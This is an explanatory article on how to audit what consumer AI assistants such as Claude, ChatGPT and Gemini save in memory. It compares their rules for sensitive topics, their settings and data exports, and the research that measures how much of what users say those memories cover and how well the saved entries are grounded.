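| Gemini saved info, August 2026 | Suspected violations of Google's terms | Not saved | Google doesn't specify | Not while Google's systems flag the content |
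| Gemini Personal Intelligence, January 2026 | Unprompted assumptions about sensitive data | Available, but held back | Google doesn't specify | Nothing to fill; the user can ask directly |
| Copilot, older consumer app | Demographic and other sensitive data | Not saved | Microsoft describes no notice of an omission | Health only, through Copilot Health |
| Copilot, new consumer app, October 2026 | No topic named on the controls page | Unclear | Unclear | The user can ask Copilot to save the fact and check the list |
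| Microsoft 365 Copilot, May to October 2026 | No topic named; employers can't add one | Saving is on | "Memory updated" when it saves | Yes, on request |
| Meta AI, March 2026 | Unnamed topics, unless the user asks; unsafe or inappropriate details | Not saved | "Memory updated" when it saves; a message when it refuses a request | Yes for the unnamed topics, no for the rest |

The fourth column affects how Marta counts, because she can't have chosen an omission she didn't know about. In most of these products, the assistant doesn't tell users when it leaves out something they mentioned in passing. Users who ask for a fact to be saved are more likely to learn of a refusal, but they are also the most likely to check anyway.

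### Exclusions by setting, place and account

An assistant can leave a fact about a permitted topic out of memory because of where the user mentioned it, such as in a private chat. Private modes differ in whether the user can later let the assistant use what she said. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can draw on existing memories if the user allows it, and if she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary conversation that ChatGPT may use later. ChatGPT also has locked chats, whose new messages don't personalize other conversations until the user permanently unlocks the chat. Claude doesn't keep an incognito chat in the user's history, so she would have to repeat anything she later wanted remembered, although on a business plan her employer can still export the chat.

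Gemini's option to turn off Personal Intelligence for a single chat is easy to misread. It stops Gemini from personalizing that chat, but Google warns on the feature's help page that Gemini can still use what the user types there to personalize other chats. Someone who wants to keep a family quarrel out of those chats would need to use a temporary chat instead.

Memory settings also differ in what they delete when turned off. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, turning off personalization from chat history removes what Copilot had inferred from old chats, but turning it back on within 30 days restores it. The older consumer Copilot lost its memories when a user turned personalization off, while the new one keeps saved memories until the user deletes them. An auditor who finds an almost empty memory should therefore check whether anyone has changed the settings before blaming the model.

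Projects divide a memory without deleting anything. Claude has project memories, and ChatGPT has a project-only option that stops context from passing into or out of a project. If Marta discusses her grant inside a project, the report's deadline belongs in that project's memory. She needs a separate reference list for the project, or she will record the deadline as a gap in her general memory, where it was never meant to be stored.

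Age and region can determine whether a user has a memory to audit. Google's saved-info feature isn't available to anyone under 18, and parents can manage the memory of a teenager's linked ChatGPT account. As of March 2026, Google's Personal Intelligence was available only to adults in the United States with a personal account, a paid plan and Gemini set to English. Google was still releasing it gradually, so some of these limits have probably loosened. The older Copilot offered no personalization in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. OpenAI gave its June 2026 system first to paying subscribers in the US, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. Users in different countries who compared their ChatGPT memories that summer may therefore have been comparing different systems.

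A company's products don't always share a memory. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that the August merger did not include Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes a memory for one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger but does not describe one for group chats.

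Employers can also restrict what is saved. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off until an account owner allows it. Saving sensitive topics requires the owner to turn on a separate setting and each employee to opt in. If the owner later turns memory off, Claude permanently deletes everyone's entries, so an employee may lose a year of notes because of a decision she never heard about.

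The strictest rules apply to regulated work. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organizations with public-sector agreements, custom data-retention agreements, or agreements under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI leaves its newer memory off by default. Administrators can enable it, but OpenAI's contract for handling patient data doesn't cover the feature, and staff are not supposed to enter patient information while using it. If a nurse's assistant remembers nothing from yesterday's shift, the cause is probably one of these rules rather than a malfunction.

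### One default, two users

Jonas, another invented user, has the same Claude plan as Marta and has never changed a setting. He has no illness and has told Claude nothing medical. Each of them has a reference list of 40 facts. Eight of Marta's concern her health, including the diagnosis, the soy sauce, the iron tablets and a hospital appointment every spring. Suppose Claude saves three-quarters of the facts that its rules allow.

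Claude then holds 30 of Jonas's 40 facts, or 75%. It can save only 32 of Marta's 40, so it holds 24, or 60%. Claude saved 75% of the permitted facts for both of them, so the whole 15-point difference comes from the rule. An auditor should therefore report coverage of the full list, to show how much is missing for Marta, and coverage of the permitted facts, to show how well the model takes notes.

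Even the full figure understates the difference, because Marta's health facts are relevant to so many of her requests. If she asks for 20 recipes, restaurants or travel plans in a month, she has to mention coeliac disease 20 times. If she forgets one time in ten, two of the answers won't account for it. Jonas only has to mention once that he dislikes coriander, because Claude is allowed to remember it.

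Still, there are good privacy reasons for the default. One switch covers both Marta's diet and another person's HIV status, and a stored fact can reappear unexpectedly, for instance while the user is sharing her screen with a colleague. A model can also attach a fact to the wrong person. Venkatachary's example is Gemini inferring that a user loves heavy metal because he bought concert tickets for his brother. The same mistake would be much worse if the user had asked about his brother's antidepressants, and the brother never agreed to have his information stored.

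Memories can also reach people other than the user. Administrators can search employees' saved memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the new consumer Copilot may use saved memories to personalize ads. Neither practice is Anthropic's, but both are reasons to be careful about what any assistant saves.

The rule mainly stops Marta's illness from coming up unasked in other conversations. It does little to reduce what Anthropic holds about her, because the remark stays in her chat history.

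On balance the default is defensible, because a user can't take back a disclosure, while Marta can fix an omission by changing a setting and repeating a few facts. The process for doing so is harder to defend. Claude explains the exclusion only once, and one switch covers every sensitive topic, so she can't allow health without also allowing politics and religion. These inconveniences fall almost entirely on people with something in the excluded categories, and Jonas may never learn that the setting exists. Anthropic could keep its default and remove much of the unfairness by offering a separate switch for health and saving the remark that triggered the notice.

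More notices wouldn't necessarily help. The Next Web relays an objection from David Gewirtz of ZDNET that a warning each time the subject comes up may not reassure someone who is struggling and wants help. Marta probably wouldn't mind a notice about gluten, but a person who talks to Claude about depression most evenings might well stop, or turn the setting off and lose the entries already there.

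People with a fact on the never-saved list can't make the repair. Someone on a work visa may have to explain her status every time she asks about a job, a trip abroad or a change of address. Exposure could harm her far more than Marta, so Anthropic has a stronger reason for the rule. But she can't change the rule, and knowing about it doesn't make the omission her choice. The omission still counts as a gap if she is likely to need the fact.

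## Comparing a user's memories with the conversations behind them

The health rule accounts for eight of the 16 facts missing from Marta's Claude memory. To explain the other eight, she has to compare the memory with the conversation log to see whether she ever told Claude each fact, when, and what Claude wrote down afterwards. Most users can get both records, though not always in one download.

### Getting both records

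Marta can copy Claude's memory without opening each topic in the settings by asking Claude in a chat to write out its memories verbatim, as Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* suggests for backups. The data export is better evidence because no model has to compose it, and Anthropic states that it includes all memory data. *See everything Claude remembers about you*, a page from MemoryPlugin, which sells a shared memory for several assistants, says that the entries are in memories.json, which also records when each topic last changed.

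Those times could help explain the missing facts. If the topic about Marta's family last changed in September, Claude added nothing to it when she mentioned her nephew's exams in October. MemoryPlugin also reports that some exports contain the older, summary-style memory. If Marta's does, she can compare her old memory with the new one, even though she missed Anthropic's September deadline.

With ChatGPT, Marta will probably have to collect her memories and her conversations separately. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file with the user's chat history, "other relevant account data" and a viewer for searching the conversations, but doesn't mention memory. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a guide from a project developing a common format for assistants' memories, lists the files in exports from February 2026, and none of them contains memory entries.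 MemoryPlugin says explicitly that the export leaves out saved memories. Marta should check her own ZIP, since OpenAI may have changed the contents, but she should also copy the memory page by hand on the day she requests the export.

People with older accounts can also search their export for the phrase "Model set context updated", which ChatGPT left in the conversation file when it saved an entry under the 2024 system. A user whose list had vanished recommended this search in *Memory all deleted and wiped clean with 4o launch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, and suggested copying out each entry. The search also shows which conversation an entry came from, and it can turn up entries that the user has since deleted. It probably won't find memories that ChatGPT now writes in the background, outside any conversation.

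In Takeout, Google's download service, a user's Gemini chats are under "My Activity". The box marked "Gemini" covers only Gems, which are customized versions of the assistant, according to Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*. Google doesn't list the memory summary among the contents, so the user has to copy that from the settings. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, so the log behind an old memory may be gone. Takeout can repeat an export on a schedule, which would preserve the log for a later audit.

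| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to read the memory | Settings, by topic | Settings: a summary or, in the older version, a list | Settings: a summary |
| How to export | Settings, on the web or desktop app | Settings or OpenAI's Privacy Portal | Google Takeout |
| Usual wait | A short delay | Up to 7 days | A few hours to a few days |
| Life of the download link | 24 hours | 24 hours if requested in settings | 7 days |
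| What the export contains | Conversations, account data, memory | Conversations, files, account data | Chats, generated media, uploads, Gems |
| What may be missing | Contents of uploaded files, for Team and Enterprise members | Memory entries; deleted chats | The memory summary; chats past the deletion date |
| Who may be unable to export | Team and Enterprise members, unless an owner allows it | Business, Enterprise and Healthcare users | Google names no group |

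Files missing from an export can make an accurate memory look invented. For example, if Marta uploaded a contract to the Team account her employer gave her, Claude might correctly note her start date from it, but the date would not appear in the exported conversation.

People protected by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can also formally request a copy of the personal data a company processes about them, including any data missing from its standard download. Article 15(3) entitles them to this copy as part of their right of access. If Marta lives in the EU, she can ask for her saved memories, any profile or summary the company has derived from her chats, and the date of each item. OpenAI accepts privacy requests through the same portal that supplies exports.

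She should name those items in the request. Participants in Zannettou's study of ChatGPT memories used their right of access to get their histories, but the researchers still had to pick the memory entries out of the conversation files.

### An audit in one hour

A full reference list takes an afternoon to make, which is longer than most people will spend. You can make a shorter version without an export, using only the assistant's memory page and the chat history in the app.

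1. Spend ten minutes writing down ten facts the assistant should know, one to a line, before opening the memory page.
2. Spend 15 minutes reading ten old conversations, chosen by date and not by title, and add ten facts from them that you would want kept.
3. Take five minutes to copy the memory page into a document. Then open a new chat, ask for every stored memory word for word, and copy that too.
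4. Spend 15 minutes marking each of the 20 facts as present, changed or missing.
5. Spend ten minutes on the missing ones. Find the conversation, check whether it was private or inside a project, and check whether the topic is one the product excludes.
6. Use the last five minutes to read the memory for entries that are wrong or that you can't place.

The third step calls for two copies because they may differ. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes asking ChatGPT what it knew about her personal life. The answer didn't fully match her list of saved memories, and she suspected that ChatGPT had searched her old chats to produce it. Anthropic publishes a more demanding prompt for people moving to Claude from another assistant. It requests the date of each entry and the user's own wording, forbids summarizing, and ends with a question about whether the list is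 complete. A "yes" is weak evidence, since the model may not have seen the whole store.

The two halves of the list are worth scoring separately. Facts the user recalls at once tend to be ones they have mentioned many times, so the assistant has had many chances to save them. If the memory has nine of the ten facts Marta recalled unaided but only three of the ten she found in old chats, the overall score is 60%. The separate scores are more useful because they show that Claude keeps little of what she mentions only once.

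Twenty facts also give only a rough estimate. If they were a random sample of everything she wanted kept, a score of 12 out of 20 would be compatible with true coverage of about 39% to 78%. The hour is enough to find and fix a few gaps, but not to tell whether Claude remembers better than it did last month.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Zannettou and eight colleagues compared memories with conversations on a larger scale in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly three-quarters were men, and almost all came from Europe or the United States.

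The researchers searched the donated files for the message that ChatGPT left when it updated its memory, then traced each update to the user's message before it. They found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 of the 80 people. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user queries.

ChatGPT therefore wrote an entry after about 9% of those queries. The rate across all the donors' chats must have been lower, because the researchers counted only conversations with at least one entry. Eighty people had at least 100 conversations each, or at least 8,000 in total, so if the search covered all of these, no more than about 13% of conversations produced any memory. An auditor looking for gaps would want to start with the rest, which the researchers didn't analyse.

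Some messages don't need their own memory entry. A request to fix a comma contains nothing worth saving, and if a user mentions the same dog in 40 messages, one entry is enough for all of them. The 91% figure therefore also doesn't measure how much ChatGPT lost of what it should have kept.

Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory", and the researchers attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT acting on its own. The phrases they give are all English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed requests in other languages, such as "merk dir das" (German for "remember that"). Even with a fairly large undercount, ChatGPT would still have made most of the decisions. Users who seldom tell an assistant what to save also leave it to decide what to omit.

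GPT-4o assigned the labels behind the study's figure of 28% for personal data. It also put 7% of the entries in more sensitive categories, mostly health. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 73% of the time, so the 28% and 7% figures are approximate. GPT-4o's labels for psychological content were more reliable, matching the human labels 93% of the time. It found such content in 52% of the entries, though the category includes ordinary preferences as well as entries like one describing a fear of failure in career decisions.

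These findings describe the saved-memories system, which OpenAI began replacing in June 2026. The researchers' search could not detect the background profile that ChatGPT also began keeping in April 2025. The study counts entries ChatGPT wrote, whether or not it still held them when participants donated their data, so the 2,050 could include entries that users had since deleted or ChatGPT had since revised.

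### Why 84% is not a coverage score

The study's abstract reports that 84% of the memories "are directly grounded in user context". This figure is an average word overlap. For each entry, the researchers calculated what fraction of its words also appeared in the text they compared it with, and then they averaged those fractions. The figure doesn't mean that they found 84% of the entries to be supported, or that ChatGPT remembered 84% of what people told it.

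Word overlap is a crude test of whether a memory entry is true. If Marta types "The grant report is not due in November any more", the entry "Grant report due in November" is false even though all its words appear in her message. An entry can also be correct without sharing any words with the message, as when Jonas types "I can't stand coriander" and the entry reads "Dislikes cilantro".

The result also depends heavily on the comparison text. The average overlap was 47% when the researchers compared each entry with only the message that triggered it. It rose to 63% when they added the user's earlier messages in the same conversation, to 70% when they added memories already saved from that conversation, and to 84% when they added memories from the user's past conversations. But ChatGPT wrote those memories, and its entries often share wording. Many begin with "User", for example, which matches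 any older entry that begins the same way. The 84% therefore partly measures how much ChatGPT repeats its own notes, and 63% is the highest figure based only on the user's messages.

The researchers also ran a better test of grounding. They gave GPT-4o each entry with the user's text and had it rate how well the text supported the entry, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated). With the fullest text available, GPT-4o gave the following ratings.

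| GPT-4o's rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarized (4 or 5) | 77% |
| Logically inferred (3) | 14% |
| Weakly supported (2) | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted (1) | 4% |

Two researchers checked 50 of the entries by hand and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana" after the user asked for bands like Nirvana. Some ratings were probably too low, because ChatGPT had drawn on an uploaded file that GPT-4o was not given. Taken at face value, the last two rows amount to roughly 185 doubtful entries, or nearly three for each person with a memory, which is a good reason to keep the sixth step of the one-hour audit.

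So most of what ChatGPT wrote had a basis in what people told it. But neither the overlap nor the ratings can reveal omissions, because both start from entries that exist. If ChatGPT had kept only the best-supported entry for each of the 65 people, grounding would have risen to nearly 100% even as coverage fell sharply.

To measure coverage, the researchers would have needed to start from the users' statements instead. They had the conversations and could have done this for a sample, but they were asking whether the memories were faithful.

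### How much more a memory could have held

The study does contain one calculation that bears on omissions. The researchers wanted to know how much ChatGPT would reveal about people if it took notes on every message, as part of their work on a tool that rewrites queries to disclose less. They trained three open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, either by fine-tuning them on about 87 examples from five users or by showing them ten examples in the prompt. Then they had the imitators write memories for messages that ChatGPT had passed over, and compared the two sets with a measure called information gain:

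IG(Y|X) = 1 − (1/|Y|) × Σ over y in Y of [ max over x in X of max(0, cos(e(y), e(x))) ]

Here X is the set of memories ChatGPT wrote, Y is the set the imitator wrote, and |Y| is the number of memories in Y. The function e turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos gives the similarity of two such lists, where 1 is the closest match. The formula takes the similarity between each of the imitator's memories and the closest memory in ChatGPT's set, averages these similarities, and subtracts the average from 1.

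Suppose the imitator writes three memories about Marta. One nearly repeats an existing entry (similarity 0.9), another covers a related subject (0.6), and the third is mostly new (0.2). The average similarity is about 0.57, so the information gain is about 0.43.

The gain of the imitators' memories over ChatGPT's was 0.41 for the fine-tuned models and 0.46 for the prompted ones. The gain of ChatGPT's memories over the imitators' was only 0.09 and 0.11. The imitators' larger set therefore contained close counterparts to nearly everything in ChatGPT's, plus a good deal that ChatGPT's lacked.

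This is evidence that users' messages held material that the saved memories didn't, but 0.46 is an average distance in meaning, not the share of facts that ChatGPT missed. Three memories that each resembled an existing entry moderately well could produce the same score as Marta's mixture. The imitators also took notes whether or not a message deserved one, so trivia raises the gain, as would anything they made up. Part of the asymmetry arises because the imitators worked through about 13,600 messages, while ChatGPT had written 2,050 entries, so each of ChatGPT's entries had many more chances of a near match.

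A count from the data preparation may be more telling. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase any of the 22,971 queries that contained personal data. It rephrased 12,784 messages for which ChatGPT had saved nothing. One of the study's examples of a message to rephrase is "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", which plainly reveals something that could matter later. Many of the 12,784 must have repeated facts already in memory or mentioned things of no lasting interest, but nobody has sorted them. Sorting them would extend the study from grounding to coverage. Laboratory tests of extraction don't need this step because they plant known facts in the conversations.

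### Whether ChatGPT neglects feelings

The researchers sorted the psychological entries into types, and an entry could belong to more than one. Desires, which include preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of them, intentions in 16%, emotions in 14%, beliefs in 11%, and knowledge and percepts (what a person has experienced or perceived) in 7% each. They concluded that ChatGPT disproportionately stores lasting features of a person, such as goals, rather than passing states, such as moods, and noted that this fits OpenAI's stated policy.

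People go to an assistant because they want something, and they express a preference whenever they ask for a shorter answer or a cheaper hotel. A perfectly even sample of their remarks would therefore also be full of desires, so finding many desires in a memory doesn't show that feelings are under-recorded.

To tell whether ChatGPT under-recorded some types, we would need to know how often users expressed each one. The memories had 781 entries with desires and 153 with emotions, a ratio of about 5 to 1. If users had expressed 10,000 desires and 500 emotions, ChatGPT would have recorded a larger share of the emotions (31%) than of the desires (8%). But the memories would be the same if users had expressed 2,000 of each and ChatGPT had recorded 8% of the emotions and 39% of the desires. Counting one entry per remark, ChatGPT under-recorded emotions relative to desires only if users expressed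 fewer than about five desires for every emotion. For percepts, which had 74 entries, the threshold is between ten and eleven desires for every percept.

Labelling a sample of the conversations with the same categories would answer the question. Marta can do this on a small scale with the 20 conversations she read for her reference list. She can count the wants and feelings she expressed, then check how many of each Claude kept. Even a clear imbalance might not be a fault, because some feelings stop being useful to remember. Her irritation with a reviewer in March no longer matters, but her dread of phone calls should affect how Claude plans her week.

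### A larger collection and users' complaints

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 memories from 766 people, drawn from about 1,200 donated ChatGPT exports. The collection is larger and more international, with donors in countries including India, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and Garimella presents the results as a first pass that still needs manual checking.

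About 65% of the memories recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Users had visibly asked for only 0.6% of them, compared with 4% in Zannettou's sample. More than a third of the donors had no memories at all, so an average over only people with a memory page leaves them out.

Family details such as marital status, children or parents appeared in 3.7% of the memories. As with the figures on emotions, Garimella reports what is in the memories, not how often people talked about their families. Marta, who is missing eight family facts, therefore can't take the low figure as confirmation that assistants neglect families. Names appeared in 14.6% of entries, and more than one user in four had an entry identifying another real person, so ChatGPT was certainly saving some information about the people around its users.

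Users' complaints provide information that these collections can't, because the people complaining know what they have lost. In *Request to Restore Lost Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Barış describes asking ChatGPT to merge all its saved memories into one to make room for more. ChatGPT deleted them instead, including a year of training data and details of supplements. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* advises readers whose memories seem to be missing to check that both memory settings are on, see whether a project is using its own separate memory, and keep a backup. Marta should make a copy before she asks any assistant to tidy up its notes. On some ChatGPT plans, OpenAI also offers a version history for saved memories, which could show what a list held before a rewrite.

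Other complaints arise when an assistant saves an instruction but doesn't follow it. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask her questions one at a time. It saved several versions of the instruction but still didn't follow it reliably. Someone who judged the memory only by ChatGPT's behaviour would have concluded that the preference hadn't been saved.

Forum posts can't show how common any of this is, since people whose assistant's memory works have little reason to post. They also overrepresent sudden, visible losses. Barış could name what was missing because the list had been there the day before. When an assistant never saves a passing remark, the user has no earlier version to compare and may not remember making it.

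## Measuring what is lost in writing and rewriting notes

An auditor has to start from the conversation log to find facts that an assistant never saved. She marks the facts in the log, checks whether each one is in the memory, and counts those that are missing. Laboratory studies use the same method, but with facts that researchers planted in the conversations.

### Coverage by kind of fact

Suppose Marta audits her ChatGPT account's memory. No current published rule keeps health details out of that memory. Before she looks at it, she picks conversations by date, marks 50 facts she would want kept, and sorts them into four kinds. She then checks the memory page for each fact and asks ChatGPT about any she can't find, ruling out answers that came from a search of old chats.

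| Kind of fact | Told | Kept | Coverage | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70–97% |
| Preferences | 15 | 11 | 73% | 48–89% |
| Health and feelings | 10 | 3 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Other people | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4–62% |
| All | 50 | 33 | 66% | 52–78% |

The last column is a confidence interval, which allows for the luck of which conversations she happened to read. (These use Wilson's method, which copes well with small counts.)

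The overall figure of 66% greatly overstates how much ChatGPT kept of what Marta told it about her friends and family. Five facts are too few to establish a rate, so she shouldn't report that ChatGPT keeps a fifth of what she says about other people. She can be more confident that it is likelier to keep facts about her work. If ChatGPT were equally likely to keep both kinds of fact, only about 1 audit in 180 would produce a result this unfavourable to facts about other people.

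To estimate the rate more precisely, she should read more of the conversations in which she talks about people. If ChatGPT had kept 8 facts out of 40, coverage would still be 20%, but the range would narrow to about 10% to 35%. She would have to leave the extra facts out of the overall figure because they would make it too low.

She also needs a rule for marking, because notes seldom repeat the user's words. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) includes a usable one in its instructions to a model that grades memory updates. The grader accepts a concise summary and ignores the loss of inessential details. It counts missing information as an omission if a future assistant would probably get something wrong without it. It also gives separate verdicts on corruption (a note that changes a fact) and hallucination (a note with no support). If ChatGPT recorded that Marta's co-author is away in November instead of December,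 Marta should count the fact as not kept but list it as a corruption, because she has to remove the wrong month as well as supply the right one.

Some facts matter more than others, and some notes are half right. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, a benchmark for memory systems, handle both with a weighted score:

weighted recall = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance of fact i, and sᵢ is 1 if the memory contains all of the fact, 0.5 if it contains part and 0 if it contains none. If Marta gives each fact about health or feelings a weight of 3 and every other fact a weight of 1, her coverage falls from 66% to 39/70, or 56%. She should choose the weights before she sees the results and also report the unweighted figure.

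### Changing only what is stored

Marta's table doesn't show how much better ChatGPT would do if it kept her own words. An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, tested this by building one question-answering system and changing only what it stored. One version stored the conversation itself, cut into overlapping 512-character pieces. The other stored notes written by GPT-4o mini, which read the conversation 40 turns at a time. Both versions used the same search method and ranking step, and both used GPT-4o to answer the questions.

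The system answered questions much more accurately from the word-for-word pieces than from the notes. On LoCoMo, a set of ten long machine-written conversations, it answered 43.9% of 699 questions correctly from the pieces and 28.0% from the notes. On 500 questions from LongMemEval, it scored 67.4% with the pieces and 45.4% with the notes.

The pieces were longer than the notes, which gave the answering model more to read and could explain their advantage. But when the system could retrieve up to 60 notes for each question instead of 15, its LoCoMo score rose only to 29.2%. In a further test, the store kept original sentences in units about as small as the notes. Comparing the three stores suggests that unit size accounts for 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap, and that most of the rest comes from losing the original text.

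The damage came from replacing the conversation with notes. Keeping both did no detectable harm, with a score of 42.5%. ChatGPT and Claude keep the user's chats as well as their notes, so details missing from a note can still be found if the assistant searches old chats.

An also traced the answers to questions that the system got right from the conversation but wrong from the notes. For 58 of these questions, the wording of the answer appeared in a single turn of the conversation, so An could look for it in the store.

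- In 17 cases (29%), no stored item contained the answer.
- In 23 (40%), the words survived only in a stretch of conversation that the system had copied as background, and the model had never written them down as a fact.
- In the other 18 (31%), the model had extracted the fact, but the system failed to find it when it was needed.

So about seven in ten of these failures happened when the model wrote the notes, before anyone had asked a question.

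The design of the notes explains some of this. The extracting model had to file everything as one of eight types: decision, to-do, key fact, reminder, insight, personal attribute, event or relationship. These types help determine what the memory can contain. Marta's dread of phone calls doesn't clearly fit any of them, and the model often failed to treat feelings as key facts. But having a suitable type isn't always enough. The model didn't record as a fact that Caroline, one of the LoCoMo speakers, is single, although that would fit under personal attributes. In An's reading, the extractor is more likely to record what people state outright than what they imply.

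Notes work very well when the facts fit their form. In a set of artificial conversations, each planted fact matched exactly one note, and the questions required the system to combine several facts. Notes scored 81%, while the best system that searched the original text scored 55.5%. A user who tests a new assistant by telling it "My dog is called Rex" is testing it on this easy kind of fact, and will probably overestimate how well it remembers.

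The notes had one advantage on LoCoMo too. When asked trick questions that the conversation couldn't answer, the system declined 15.0% of the time using the notes and 6.5% using the text. Both rates are poor, and the notes probably did better because they contain less material for a wrong answer.

When the LoCoMo test was repeated with a Claude model writing the notes and answering the questions, the gap was slightly larger, 53.9% to 33.2%, so the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI's models. The experiment is good evidence that extraction loses material that later answers need. Marta can't use it to work out how much ChatGPT loses today, because ChatGPT uses newer models than GPT-4o and OpenAI's own instructions.

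### How much depends on the note-taker

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) found a much smaller loss. They compared raw text, extracted facts and session summaries on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. With the usual search by similarity of meaning, raw text scored 77.9%, extracted facts 72.2% and summaries 70.1%. On the same mix of questions, An's scores were 65.1% for text and 39.7% for notes. Extraction lowered the score by about 6 points in Yuan, Su and Yao's study and 25 in An's.

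The instructions are a likely reason. Yuan and colleagues told their model to extract every meaningful piece of information and warned it that a missed fact is lost forever. Another possible reason is that they used a newer model, GPT-5-mini. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) supports the first explanation. It compares several extraction methods and concludes that less selective extraction better preserves what later answers need. A company could presumably keep many of the facts it now loses just by telling its model to extract more, but the memory would be longer and more cluttered.

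Yuan and colleagues also found that the search method mattered more than the form of the notes. Averaged over the three kinds of store, accuracy was 57.1% with keyword search and 77.2% when the system combined two searches and had a model rank the results. So an assistant that seems to have forgotten a fact may have written it down but failed to find it.

Extracted facts may help with some questions. According to Kfir and Kfir, the study behind LongMemEval found that storing facts instead of full sessions lowered accuracy overall but raised it on questions that draw on several sessions. This is plausible because five short facts from five chats are easier to combine than five transcripts. But in An's experiment, the notes scored only 34.7% on these questions, against 62.8% for the text. The benefit seems to depend on how the system writes its facts, so an auditor shouldn't assume it.

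The length of a conversation also affects how much is lost. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) joined LongMemEval's sessions together, so Mem0 received the same material in longer and more jumbled conversations. As the sessions grew, Mem0 wrote fewer notes with less text in them and lost more of the evidence needed to answer the questions. The researchers were promoting a rival system that keeps the original text, so they had a reason to look for this weakness. But their concern that LongMemEval's sessions are unrealistically short is fair, since they average about 2,100 tokens, while one measurement of real use found an average of 5,400 tokens per request.

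Marta should therefore note the length of each conversation beside the facts she takes from it. Suppose she asks about work in short chats and talks about her family in long ones that also cover other topics. ChatGPT might then lose family facts because they came up in long chats, not because they are about her family. She can check by comparing how often it keeps family facts from short chats and work facts from long ones.

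### Benchmarks that score the notes themselves

Chen and colleagues compared each memory system's notes with a list of facts it should have recorded, whereas most memory tests grade answers to questions. They generated conversations for 20 simulated users, with about 15,000 listed facts, and fed the sessions to each system in order. A longer version of the benchmark adds a large amount of unrelated chat to the same histories.

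| System | Listed facts extracted | Same, with unrelated chat added | Updates missed, without the added chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 82% | 37% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 53% | 82% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 3% | 74% |
| Memobase | 15% | 6% | 94% |

The systems tested are developers' tools, not ChatGPT or Claude, and several of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS. But given the same conversations, one system kept three-quarters of the facts and another kept about a seventh.

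Most of the missed updates happen because the system never recorded the original fact. If it never recorded Marta's old job, for example, it has no entry to revise when she mentions her new one. One failure to extract a fact can therefore produce several errors later.

The systems did better on weighted recall, where Mem0 rose from 43% to 65%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems put important facts first. Part of the rise may come from the weighted score giving half marks for incomplete notes.

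MemOS had high coverage, but in the longer histories it stored almost 100,000 entries, several for every listed fact. It also left out only 29% of the planted distractors, which were false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. Mem0 left out 88% of them, largely because it stored so little. Reporting coverage without checking grounding would therefore favour a system that stores everything.

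The benchmark also divides the facts into events, personal traits and relationships. Without the added chat, Supermemory got 32% of the traits right, 29% of the events and 21% of the relationships. Mem0 showed a milder form of this pattern, and MemOS was about equally good at all three. These differences are all much smaller than the drop from 90% to 20% in Marta's invented table. If a real audit found a drop that large, she should look for a specific cause, such as a rule, a setting or a few very long chats.

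A later result suggests that low coverage isn't inherent in note-taking. *MemReader* (2026) describes a small model trained specifically to extract memories, which recovered 96.6% of the listed facts on the version of HaluMem without the added chat. But HaluMem's conversations are designed to convey those facts. In real chats, it can be unclear whether a remark like "ugh, my sister again" contains a fact at all.

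### What one score hides

OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT's June 2026 memory recalls facts better than earlier versions did, which is the best reason to doubt that findings about older systems still hold in full. The 82.8% recall score that Neowin reported measures how well ChatGPT uses facts about the user in its answers, not coverage. OpenAI gives ChatGPT a request that it can answer well only by recalling something about the user, and gives it credit if the response uses the facts correctly. In the company's example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for "my photography setup", and a good answer depends on which camera and lights the user owns.

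To answer a question correctly, ChatGPT must have stored the fact, found it and used it properly. A system that stores 80% of the facts, finds 90% of those it has stored and properly uses 95% of those it has found will answer about 68% of the questions correctly. So will a system that stores 95%, finds 75% and uses 96%. Their scores don't show that the first system needs better notes and the second needs better search.

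The average can also hide differences between kinds of fact, like those in Marta's table. If most of the test questions are about equipment, travel and food, ChatGPT could score well while remembering little about anyone's family. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown by kind of fact.

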